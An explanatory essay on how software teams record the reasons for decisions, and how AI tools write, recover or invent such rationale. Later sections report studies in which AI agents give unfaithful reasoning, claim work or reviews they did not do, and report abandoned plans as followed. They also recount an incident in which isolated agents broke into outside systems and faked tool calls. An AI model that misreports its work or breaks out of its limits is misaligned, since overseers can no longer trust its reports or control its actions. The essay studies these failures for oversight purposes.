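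One commit to OkHttp, a program that handles web connections, had a message about "Dropping ALPN support". ALPN is a way for two computers to agree on how to communicate. The message gave no reason for dropping it. A code comment mentioned a bug in Android 4.4, one issue report described the resulting crash, and another contained the workarounds developers had considered. A programmer who read only the commit message would have learned the goal but not the problem or the rejected options.

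This also shows why free text can be hard to use even when none of it is missing. Every piece of the explanation was still available, but a reader had to know that it existed and look in several places.

### Code comments

A comment is a note in the code that the computer ignores when it runs the program. A programmer who opens the code to change it will see the comment without having to search for it. Comments also take little effort to write, but Wen, Nagy and colleagues point out in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* that keeping them up to date takes substantial time and attention.

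*Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of three programs by Fluri and colleagues, in which 97% of comment changes occurred in the same revision as the related code change. Programmers who update a comment therefore nearly always do so right away, but the figure doesn't measure how often they forget, so it may make them look more careful than they are. If they change the code 1,000 times and update a comment on 100 of those occasions, the figure covers only the 100 updates, and many of the other 900 changes may have left a comment wrong.

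To investigate whether such mistakes matter, Radmanesh and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-3.5, to find changes in Apache software projects that had left a comment inconsistent with the code. These changes were about 1.5 times as likely as consistent ones to precede a commit that introduced a bug, and the difference was greatest immediately after the inconsistency appeared. The outdated comments may have misled programmers. But a programmer in a hurry is more likely to forget to update a comment and to make a mistake in the code, so the correlation doesn't prove that the comments caused the bugs.

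Not all of this concerns rationale, since many comments explain only what the code does. Comments that give a reason carry much the same danger, though, and may be harder to check. A programmer can compare "returns a list of names" with the code below it, but she can't tell from the code whether "the supplier's system rejects longer names" is still true.

### Does attaching the reason to the change prevent decay?

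Comments and decision records go stale because people can change the code without updating them. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for storing structured explanations in commit messages, argues that attaching the explanation to the commit "eliminates the synchronization problem". A commit message belongs to one change, and programmers rarely edit it afterwards. If somebody replaces the code, the old message stays with the old change and the new change gets its own.

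This argument is correct about the text. If the clinic used the same method, its history might contain the entry "stopped phone calls in March because nobody is free to make them". In ten years, that entry would still describe March accurately. It can't stop matching the decision, as a separate document can.

But a permanent commit message may link to a web page that later disappears. *18 Million Links in Commit Messages* (Xiao, Baltes and colleagues, 2023) examined such links, which programmers often include instead of writing out an explanation. It describes a reviewer who asked about an unfamiliar setting in some code. The programmer replied that the explanation was in the commit message, then noticed that the linked page had already disappeared, though the commit was only six days old.

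Xiao and colleagues could not open 70% of the 6.7 million distinct links they tested, but that figure overstates the problem. Many of the dead links led to Subversion, an older version control system, and software had inserted a large number of them automatically when projects moved to Git, so little information was lost. In a sample of 1,145 links, 14% had become unavailable over time. Pages that survive can also change. Of 361 discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 61% had changed in some way after a commit message linked to them.

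Permanence is a disadvantage when links break, because a broken link in an old commit message normally stays broken, while people can repair one in a code comment. *9.6 Million Links in Source Code Comments* (2019) reports that its researchers sent active projects nine corrections for broken links, and the projects accepted all of them.

A larger problem is that the reason may no longer hold. A reader who finds the clinic's March entry usually wants to know whether the clinic should make phone calls now. The entry gives the old reason but not whether anybody is free today. She may even trust the entry too much because it is accurate about the past.

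It would be hard to measure how often the reasons in commit messages stop applying, because somebody would have to investigate each one. *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (Maipradit, Lin and colleagues, 2020) offers similar evidence from code comments. It found 133 comments in ten Java projects that marked a temporary solution and gave an explicit condition for removing it, such as "remove this after problem 11938 is fixed". Developers had already removed 93, but for 10 of the remaining 40, somebody had already fixed the problem that was delaying removal.

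In Hadoop, a program for processing large amounts of data, a developer wrote in a comment that a piece of code would change once issue 6223 was complete. Developers completed the issue and changed the code, but nobody removed the comment. When Maipradit and colleagues pointed this out, the developers agreed to remove it.

Developers often remember to remove these comments once the problem is solved. Of the comments they removed after that point, about 53% were gone the same day, though 13% remained for more than a year. But these comments are unusually easy to keep current, because each sat next to the code it concerned and named the exact event that would make it obsolete, and a program could check whether that event had happened. Most reasons don't come with a condition that software can check. "Nobody is free to make phone calls" has no issue number, so when the clinic hires a receptionist,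 no software will prompt the manager to review record number 7.

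## Can AI record or recover rationale cheaply?

Designers disliked writing down their reasons, and disliked sorting and linking them even more. AI models can do this work in seconds. Software can save the whole conversation between a person and an AI agent, or the agent can write a short account of its reasons after each piece of work. A model can also search old messages for reasons that people mentioned in passing, or compose a rationale for a decision already made. These methods all take very little of the decision-maker's time, but they differ in how much work they leave for other people and how often they produce a reason that nobody actually had.

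### Saving the whole transcript

Git AI is a free extension to Git that tracks code written by agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Each time an agent adds or changes code, it reports the lines to Git AI. When a programmer commits the code, Git AI attaches a note that links each of those lines to the agent, the model and the conversation that led to it. The programmer doesn't have to write anything extra.

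Git's "git blame" command shows who last changed a line of code, so a puzzled reader knows whom to ask. Git AI's *Agent Blame* argues that this is little help when agents write more than 90% of the code, and that developers now work too fast to document their intent. Git AI's version of the command names the agent instead, and its "ask" command lets programmers query the prompts behind a piece of code.

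The link between the code and the conversation can break. Programmers often combine or reorder old commits, which replaces them with new ones that have no notes. Git AI repairs this by rewriting its notes, but it still loses track when somebody renames a file with Git's own command. The conversation can also be missing even when the link works. For Codex Cloud, an online version of OpenAI's coding agent, Git AI's *Codex Cloud* says that line tracking is available but that saving prompts and tool use is "coming soon". A reader can learn that the agent wrote a line, but not what anybody asked it to do. This gap may close soon, since Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* announces that the project is now part of OpenAI.

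Even a complete transcript can be hard to use. According to *Lore*, the transcript for a single feature may run to thousands of tokens (word fragments). It will include ideas the programmer dropped and instructions she later reversed. A model can search it for her, but she then depends on the model's interpretation.

A transcript has the advantage of keeping people's own words. If the clinic manager types "skip the calls, we've got nobody to make them", the software saves that sentence exactly, and nobody has to decide in advance whether it will matter. In the original example, though, she typed only her request and her approval.

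People may also type less if they know the software saves every word. The General Motors employees who took no notes at safety meetings could still talk freely. But an engineer who wants to keep a doubt out of a saved transcript can't mention it to the agent, and the agent may then do worse work.

### Having the agent write down its reasons

*Lore* proposes a shorter record. When an agent finishes a change, the options and constraints it considered are usually still in the text it is working from. Before that text disappears, the agent records them in a few labeled lines in the commit message. Git already supports such lines, called trailers, so a project can store them without new software.

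The main example in *Lore* is a program that silently logs people out during long operations. The login tokens that prove who they are expire, and the login service doesn't report this consistently. The fix treats a whole family of error codes as a sign that a token has expired and requests a new one.

| Field | What it records | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | A rule that shaped the decision and may still apply | The login service can't report whether a token is still valid |
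| Rejected | An option turned down, and why | Making tokens last 24 hours, which security policy forbids |
| Confidence | Low, medium or high | High |
| Scope-risk | How much the change could affect | Narrow |
| Reversibility | How easily somebody could undo it | Clean |
| Directive | An instruction for whoever changes the code next | Don't handle fewer errors without checking how the login service behaves |
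| Tested | What the agent checked | One expired token |
| Not-tested | What it did not check | A login service that takes more than half a second to start |

Without the directive, a programmer tidying this code might well think that handling so many errors was careless and cut the list down, which could bring the logouts back. Most teams also would not write an architecture decision record for a decision this small, so the reason would probably be lost without the trailers.

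Tang and colleagues found that architects' records often left out a design's weaknesses. The "Not-tested" field addresses this gap by prompting for untested behavior every time, and an agent has no career reason to leave it out. But every field is optional, and an agent's stated reasons and confidence may not be accurate.

Agents would also be the main readers. Before changing a file, an agent could run a command that collects all earlier entries about it, and the "Rejected" entries should keep it from retrying an approach that was already ruled out. Another command would look for constraints that may be out of date, although somebody would still have to check whether the security policy had changed.

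*Lore* describes the overhead as "review, not authoring". It concedes that people may approve poor entries without reading them, and suggests a command to validate entries. Software can easily check an entry's form, but checking whether the agent ever considered a 24-hour token is much harder.

*Lore* is a proposal, and its author has not reported a trial. It suggests that two teams work on the same project for six months, one using the trailers and the other using ordinary commit messages. The trial would measure how often agents succeed, how long they take, how often they suggest something already rejected and how many rounds of review their changes need. With only two teams, a difference could just mean that one had better programmers. These measures also wouldn't show whether the entries were true.

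### Summarizing what people said

The closest thing to a test is *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026), which describes software that turns transcripts of design meetings between people into architecture decision records. A model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lists the decisions it finds, then checks the list for overlaps, omissions and remarks unrelated to the design, and revises it. The software then looks up related material and writes a record of each decision in roughly Nygard's format.

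The software was tested on five meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers. Four experienced architects read the transcripts and listed 23 decisions. The software wrote 17 records, which covered about 18 of them. It missed some of the smaller ones, but in two of the meetings it recorded decisions that the transcript supported and the architects had left out. Fifteen participants also judged records from their own projects and agreed with the recorded decision in 52 of 55 cases.

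Its worst errors were additions. One participant pointed out that the record presented using a Python script as a decision, when the team had only discussed it. The same mistake might turn the clinic manager's "I suppose we could overbook a little" into "We will overbook by 5%."

The record for an online game included a requirement that the system support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody had mentioned these numbers at the meeting. They came from an unrelated project's decision record, which the software had retrieved as background. A later team could spend a lot of money meeting this requirement, and nothing in the record would lead them to doubt it.

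Da Silva and Gama conclude that the main obstacle to keeping such records could shift from writing them to the "lighter effort of reviewing" them. That is plausible, but they timed neither task, and they found that the software's long records made reviewing harder. Somebody who was at the meeting could spot the false user numbers at once, while a stranger a year later would have to search the transcript, if it still existed. So the people who made the decision have to check the record while they still remember the meeting, which is also when they are busiest.

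### Searching old documents for reasons

Much of what people said about a decision may survive in messages and discussions that nobody wrote as a record. Sun and colleagues found that the reasons for code changes were scattered across several kinds of document, and then built a program called Argus to collect them. For a given commit, Argus gathers the related discussions and code comments. An AI model then labels each sentence that gives the change's goal, the need for it or an alternative to it, and writes a short summary of each.

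The program has a lot of text to sort through. The documents relevant to the study's 63 commits contained 2,602 sentences, of which only 253 gave any part of the rationale. The researchers spent about 83 hours labeling sentences and writing reference summaries, or 79 minutes per commit. Two people labeled every sentence, so a programmer with a single question would need much less time, but few would read everything.

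Sun and colleagues used 13 of the commits to develop their instructions for the model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and the other 50 to test it. The model labeled each sentence three times, and Argus kept the labels that came up at least twice. The researchers then rated each summary from 1 to 5 on how much of the real rationale it contained.

| Type of reason | Real examples that Argus found | Labels that were correct | Rating of the summaries |
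|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 95.5% | 76.6% | 4.5 |
| Need | 91.1% | 39.2% | 3.5 |
| Alternatives | 80.0% | 15.4% | 2.1 |
| Overall | 93.2% | 51.4% | 3.8 |

Argus missed very little, but nearly half of its labels were wrong. It still narrowed 2,280 sentences to 311, so a programmer checking everything it flagged would read about six sentences per commit instead of 46.

In one successful case, a commit message said only that programmers could now add a status code to a successful response. The discussion explained that the only success code tests could check before was the standard one. Argus combined the message and the discussion into an accurate explanation of what had changed and why.

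Argus was bad at identifying rejected alternatives. It labeled 52 sentences as alternatives, but only eight of them were. One of the mislabeled sentences described a workaround that the program already contained. A second began "Another option would be", but described the option that the developers chose. Only five of the 50 commits had documented alternatives, and Argus wrote summaries of alternatives for nine commits that had none.

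Sun and colleagues chose to include too many sentences rather than miss relevant ones, because the model can't summarize a sentence that Argus has discarded. This makes sense if the reader sees the sentences, but a reader who sees only the summary can't tell that one of the "alternatives" was never an alternative.

Newer models didn't solve the problem. With the same instructions, GPT-5.2 found the same share of the real examples, but only 42% of its labels were correct, and for Gemini 3 Flash the figure was 29%. The researchers suspect that stronger models may read reasons into sentences that merely describe the code. The instructions had also been written for o4-mini, and adapting them for GPT-5.2 raised its share of correct labels to 52%.

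Twelve Java programmers tried the summaries on unfamiliar changes. In 29 of 35 ratings they agreed that the summary was helpful, and in 30 that it could save effort. Nobody measured how long the programmers took or whether they understood the change, so these results are only opinions. One programmer noticed that a summary didn't match the commit at all. Three asked for links to the original text, which Argus already stores and could display. These links would make it much easier to catch a false alternative.

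### Composing a rationale for a known decision

Sometimes only the decision survives, with no record of the discussion. A model can still explain it by drawing on what engineers usually say for and against such choices. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these explanations match experts' own. The test used 100 software problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub, each with a decision and at least one argument for it. The material dated from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

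The researchers gave five models the problem and the decision, but not the experts' arguments. They tried asking directly for the rationale, asking for advantages and disadvantages step by step, and dividing the work among five AI agents that could search the web and review each other's analysis. The table shows averages for the five models.

| | Direct request | Step by step | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
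| Arguments per decision | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Experts' arguments that the models also gave | 62.7% | 68.4% | 71.5% |
| Models' arguments that matched an expert's | 27.4% | 23.7% | 26.7% |
| Helpful, but not given by an expert | 64.5% | 69.4% | 67.6% |
| Uncertain | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Misleading | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Experts had given about two arguments per decision. The models came up with about two-thirds of these, along with many others. Most of the additional arguments were sensible and few were misleading, although a direct request still produced about one misleading argument for every seven decisions.

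In one of these, GPT-3.5 claimed that running parts of a program separately would use the computer's resources more efficiently, but it overlooked the overhead of passing data between the parts. Only 16% of the rationales from a direct request discussed any weaknesses. When the instructions asked for disadvantages, the model took the data-passing overhead into account. Supporters of the old notations had claimed that the notations would help people in much the same way.

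The value of the "helpful" arguments depends on the reader's question. A programmer deciding whether to keep a design can use a good argument no matter who thought of it, as with Gruber and Russell's calculated explanations. But someone who wants to know why the team chose the design gets a list in which only about a quarter of the arguments match the experts', and the matching ones aren't marked. The share that were real reasons may be a little higher, since people rarely post every reason they have.

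The models in this study, which included GPT-4, are now old. Newer ones would probably make fewer technical mistakes, but they would still lack information about the particular team. *Context Matters* gives some idea of how much that information helps. It asked models to write a complete decision record from its title alone, or from the title and earlier records from the same project, and compared the results with the human-written records. From the title alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an average of 1,123 tokens, while the human records averaged 527. With the three previous records, it averaged 680 tokens and came closer to the human version. Given five earlier records, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a local computer, produced records closer to the human ones than the much larger Gemini did from the title alone.

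But these scores measure only resemblance. *Context Matters* includes a real record titled "Use Jest as the Testing Framework" (Jest is a program for testing JavaScript code). A model can list Jest's advantages from general knowledge, but the reason for such a choice may be that somebody on the team had used it before. Da Silva and Gama cite research in which inexperienced engineers very often chose technology for that reason. In such a case, a model that supplied good technical arguments would make the choice look more carefully considered than it was.

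Readers may even prefer the embellished version. In *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs*, Dhar, Kakran and colleagues (2025) trained models on existing decision records, which made the output closer to real records on automatic measures. Human evaluators, including outside architects, did not consistently prefer this output. Dhar and colleagues think practitioners may value a richer rationale more than a close match. That preference is reasonable if practitioners want a good explanation of a design, but it makes their approval weak evidence that the explanation is historically accurate.

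### Checking instead of writing

Adding the structure that people found so burdensome is the easy part for a model. A model can classify and link people's ideas after a meeting, without interrupting anyone. From the same notes, it can produce an IBIS outline for one reader and a list sorted by type of patient for another. Incremental formalization is now much more practical because organizing the notes later takes almost no effort.

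However, a model may fill in more than it was told. If the clinic manager's remarks cover only two of the four links in a QOC table, a human recorder might ask her about the others. A model could easily fill in all four, and the table wouldn't show which two were guesses.

The work therefore moves from writing to checking, and often from the writer to somebody else.

| Method | Work at the time of the decision | Work for a later reader | Typical error |
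|---|---|---|---|
| Save the transcript | Almost none | Searching a long conversation | Misreading a remark or missing it |
| Have a model distill the reasons | Checking each entry | Little, if somebody checked | Recording an idea as a decision, or adding details |
| Search old documents | None | Comparing each reason with its source | Taking an unrelated remark for a reason |
| Compose a rationale | None | Asking the people who decided, if possible | Giving a sensible reason that nobody had |

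Checking every record when it is written isn't always worthwhile. Suppose a model's unchecked record has a one in ten chance of misleading its reader and wasting 240 minutes. Each use then wastes 24 minutes on average. A two-minute check by the designer that catches every error would save time overall only if the chance that somebody will use the record is above 2 ÷ 24, or about 8%.

The reader could do the checking instead. If this took five minutes and worked equally well, it would take less time overall than checking every record at the start, as long as people used fewer than 40% of the records. But the reader needs something to check against, such as the original sentence that Argus can point to or the original words in a saved transcript. With a composed rationale, she would have to ask the people who made the decision, and if they were easy to reach, she could have asked them in the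 first place.

### Reasons that nobody expressed

None of these methods can recover a reason that nobody expressed. Sun and colleagues read every relevant document they had linked to their 63 commits, and for 29 they found no statement of why the change was needed. They found no constraints at all. One commit had an empty message and no discussion, so even a perfect version of Argus would have had nothing to summarize.

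The clinic has the same problem, because the manager never told the agent about the staff shortage. A search of the clinic's documents would find the shortage only if she had complained about it somewhere else, perhaps in an email to the doctors. A model asked to explain the decision might guess it, but a later reader could not tell that guess from a wrong one.

A model that searched the patient files could still warn the manager about patients without mobile phones before she approved the plan. But the files couldn't show that she already knew about these patients or what she wanted the clinic to do for them.

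The agent could ask her why she was willing to drop the calls. Typing "There's nobody to make them" would take her a few seconds, and software could do the rest of the recording, but she would still have to answer.

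## Is the reason an AI gives the reason it acted on?

Suppose the clinic's agent takes its 5% overbooking figure from a web page advertising appointment software, and would have proposed 10% if the page had recommended 10%. The note it adds to its plan gives a different, sensible reason: overbooking by 5% keeps the doctors busy when some patients fail to come.

The note is then a *justification*, a good argument for the choice, rather than a *causal account*, which would describe what produced the choice. A stated reason is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* sets a strict standard, under which a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. The agent's note fails that standard because it leaves out the web page.

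### When a justification is enough

For some readers, it hardly matters whether the stated reason is the one acted on. In *A Rational Design Process*, Parnas and Clements (1986) argued that software teams should write the documents a rational process would have produced, although nobody ever designs that way. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers learn important facts halfway through and have to backtrack, and some designers start a project to try out a favorite idea. If a later change made a document wrong, Parnas and Clements wanted the team to rewrite it as though the change had been part of the original design.

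Parnas and Clements compared this to mathematics. A mathematician's first proof is often tortuous, and the published one is usually quite different, because readers want to know whether the theorem is true and don't need to know how it was discovered. A maintainer likewise wants to understand the program. As evidence, Parnas and Clements described a requirements document for a military aircraft's software. Testers were still using the document years after the software entered service, but it is only one example, and it came from a project meant to demonstrate their method.

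Parnas and Clements set limits on "faking" a rational design process. They wanted the documents to describe the program accurately and to mark any missing information. They also departed from the ideal by recording every alternative the designers had considered and rejected, with the reasons, so an invented alternative would break their rules.

By this standard, the agent's overbooking note could serve the clinic's next manager well, wherever the 5% came from.

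An investigator needs the causal account. If overbooking leaves sick patients waiting for hours, the investigator will want to know about the web page, because the agent may have taken other figures from it or used it to plan for other clinics. Rewriting old documents to match the latest design would also destroy the record that the investigator needs to reconstruct the sequence of events.

The same is true for anyone deciding whether to supervise the agent less, since they have to predict what it will do next. For a clinic whose patients nearly always come, an agent that worked from attendance figures would propose less overbooking, while one that copied the advertisement would still propose 5%.

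### Planting a hint

A model's reasoning trace, also called its *chain of thought*, looks like a causal account. To test whether it is one, researchers plant a cause of their own:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
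4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of switches with an acknowledgment divided by the number of all switches.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation was not more likely to be honest.

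These models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions, and found 10,276 cases where a model switched its answer. The models acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases, from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79% of the time, the professor's opinion 54% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before only 36% of the time. So they most often left out social influences. An agent that recommends texts because the manager once said she liked them might well mention only the cost.

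We shouldn't treat these percentages as fixed properties of a model. Chua and Evans (2025) also tested DeepSeek-R1 in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, so we have four results for that model.

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | 59% |
| Young, 2026, with one AI model as judge | 75% |
| Young, 2026, with a keyword search and three AI judges | 95% |

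The last two rows cover the same experiment and differ only in how Young decided what counted as an acknowledgment. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may have made them easier to mention. Chua and Evans's comparison between models is more informative than the absolute figures. An older type of DeepSeek model, not trained in extended reasoning, described the cue's influence only 7% of the time.

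*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out another weakness of the test, which is that a model may give the hinted answer for some reason other than the hint. If it guessed at random among four answers each time, it would miss the hinted answer without the hint and then pick it with the hint in 3/4 × 1/4 of cases, or about 19%. The hint would have had no influence in those cases, but the test would still count the model as unfaithful for not mentioning it. Most of Young's models answered most questions correctly without a hint, so they weren't guessing that often, but switches are probably most common on the questions where they were unsure.

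*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The distinction is fair, since an agent that lists three real reasons and omits a fourth hasn't invented anything. Its list may be good enough for a maintainer, but it won't satisfy an investigator if the fourth reason was the web page.

But models sometimes invent their reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model wrote a plausible argument for an answer it had been given. The argument did not match the computation that produced the answer, and nobody could have known this from the text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found related behavior without planting any hints. Models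 sometimes gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", and argued for it differently each time.

It also matters which text record keepers save. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the chain of thought with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
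|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A clinic that kept only the agent's final message would therefore lose many clues to what influenced the agent. The exact shares are uncertain because Young searched for keywords, including common words such as "source" and "pattern". A match may not refer to the hint at all, and even a mention of the hint may not disclose that the model relied on it.

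### When the model has to work something out

Chains of thought are more informative when a model can't do the task without one. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by giving models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers and the problems weren't multiple choice, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

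Some of the 131 clues stated the answer. Others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is a looser standard than Anthropic's. A model that worked through the clue's arithmetic but gave a false account of where the numbers came from would pass. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they did not do so reliably, even on hard clues. But a reader who sees the arithmetic can usually tell what happened, whatever the model says about its origin.

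METR confirmed this by having another model, OpenAI's o3, read the chains of thought without seeing the clues. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that had not. Even with this accuracy, it would produce many false alarms if clue use were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, o3 would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

METR also had to write a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. A model might describe its reasoning more openly in response to such a prompt than in ordinary work.

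For the clinic, then, the chain of thought is likely to be most useful where the agent had to calculate something. If the agent had derived the overbooking rate from two years of attendance records, the steps would probably appear in its reasoning or in a program it ran. But it could copy 5% from a web page without leaving any trace in its reasoning, because copying requires no calculation.

### What agents report about their own work

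What an agent did is much easier to check than why, because software can log every action. Researchers have therefore compared agents' reports with the logs and the finished code. A report can describe the work accurately and still give the wrong reason for it, but many stated reasons depend on claims about the work, such as "I chose texts after checking that every patient has a mobile phone".

Agents usually describe the changes they made fairly well. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests and found a strong mismatch between description and code in 1.7%. They also classified 432 descriptions that didn't fully match the code, and the most common problem, at 45%, was that the description claimed a change the agent had not made. Their automatic score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches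 in a hand-labeled sample, so the true rate may be higher. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their changes.

Agents are less reliable about what their work achieved. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked each claim in 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. This is far above 1.7% partly because a description can match the code and still be wrong about whether the code works.

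Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. About 69% overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old version.

Another 7% gave a cause that the evidence didn't establish. One agent was investigating why a program played no sound. An earlier assessment had suggested one component might not be receiving the audio, but the final report stated as fact that it carried none. If that sentence went into a decision record, later programmers might avoid the component for years because of a guess.

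Agents also exaggerate how thoroughly they have reviewed the material. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

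Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behavior, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. Still, an agent's statement that "I reviewed all the patient files and found no problems" would be weak evidence that it had reviewed them.

The most worrying result for plans that a person has approved comes from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which compared agents' plans, actions and final reports in thousands of programming sessions. On average, agents abandoned 28% of the types of step they had planned. This wasn't necessarily a fault, since people were no more likely to correct the work when an agent departed further from its plan.

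When an agent kept to its plan, its report resembled what it had done, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. So the clinic manager could approve a plan, read a report that seems to match it, and not realize that the agent had done something else. The comparison is crude, because it reduced every action to one of six types and a typical report contained only four claims. It also doesn't show that the reports were wrong about the results.

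### What people can check for themselves

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could make this comparison because the agent writes its plan and report, while other software records the log. The clinic could use the same method to check several parts of a rationale without relying on the agent's own account.

| Agent's claim | What to check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No texts go out before 8 a.m. | The setting in the messaging system, and the times of the texts sent | Why the agent chose 8 a.m. |
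| I tested the reminders | The log of the test, its result and the version tested | Whether they work in conditions the test didn't cover |
| Every patient can receive a text | The number of patient files with no mobile number | Whether the agent checked before it chose texts |
| I tried 24 hours and rejected it | A logged trial of both timings, dated before the plan | Whether the trial decided the matter |

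The date in the last row is important because a model can easily invent a rejected alternative after the decision. A trial logged before the decision at least shows that the agent tried the alternative, as Parnas and Clements's rule requires.

Agents could make such checks easier by reporting more narrowly. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming success name the version and conditions tested, point to the record that supports the claim, and list what nobody has checked. The "Tested" and "Not-tested" lines in *Lore* could do this if each linked to the log. Software can also do much of the checking. A detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 60% when they just asked it to look for such claims.

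All of this depends on a log the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

A log still can't show which reason an AI acted on, but an experiment can help. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes a test that changes the factor a model called decisive and checks whether its behavior changes accordingly. If the clinic's agent says it left out phone calls because of their cost, the manager can repeat the request and add that volunteers will make the calls for free. If the agent still leaves the calls out, cost was probably not the deciding reason.

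An investigator could test the overbooking figure in the same way, by running the request with and without the web page. Each version would need several runs, because an agent may propose different plans even when nothing has changed. The investigator would also need a log that included the page and access to the same version of the model.

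## What intent is there to record when a person only approves a plan?

The clinic manager typed one request, read the agent's plan and clicked to approve it. Software can record that click, but the record is the same whether she thought hard about every item or about none. For each part of the plan, there are four possibilities.

The approver may have *had her intent before she saw the plan*. She may have *formed it during review*, when the plan raised something new. She may have *merely gone along*, with no view of her own. Or she may have *made up a reason afterwards*, when somebody asked, and sincerely believed it. One plan can easily contain several of these cases.

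| Part of the plan | Where the manager's intent came from |
|---|---|
| Fewer missed appointments | Existed before the plan; she typed it |
| Text reminders | Unclear; she may have liked the idea as she read it, or just accepted it |
| Sending them 48 hours ahead | Merely went along |
| No phone calls | Formed during review, from something she already knew |
| 5% overbooking | Merely went along |
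| Patients without mobile phones keep coming | Presumably existed before, but the plan ignores it |

The phone calls don't fit neatly into one case. She already knew about the staff shortage, but it became a reason for something only when she read that the plan included no calls. The last case has no rows yet because nobody has asked her to explain anything.

Suppose the clinic's software has the agent write a decision record after each approval. The agent wrote in its plan that overbooking keeps the doctors busy when patients don't come, and the log shows that the manager approved the plan. The agent combines the two: "The manager chose to overbook by 5% to keep the doctors busy, and accepted slightly longer waits in return." The record is fluent and sensible, but the manager never weighed doctors' time against waiting times.

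Asking her to check the record may not help. She would notice at once if it listed 5,000 patients a day for the clinic, but she remembers no other reason for overbooking that would contradict the recorded one. When a doctor complains about the crowded waiting room in March, she may repeat the recorded reason as her own, and an investigator will then have a written record and a witness who agree.

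### Would she notice that the reason wasn't hers?

Psychologists have studied a more extreme version of this problem. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Otherwise, they usually explained a choice they had never made, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident and detailed as the explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

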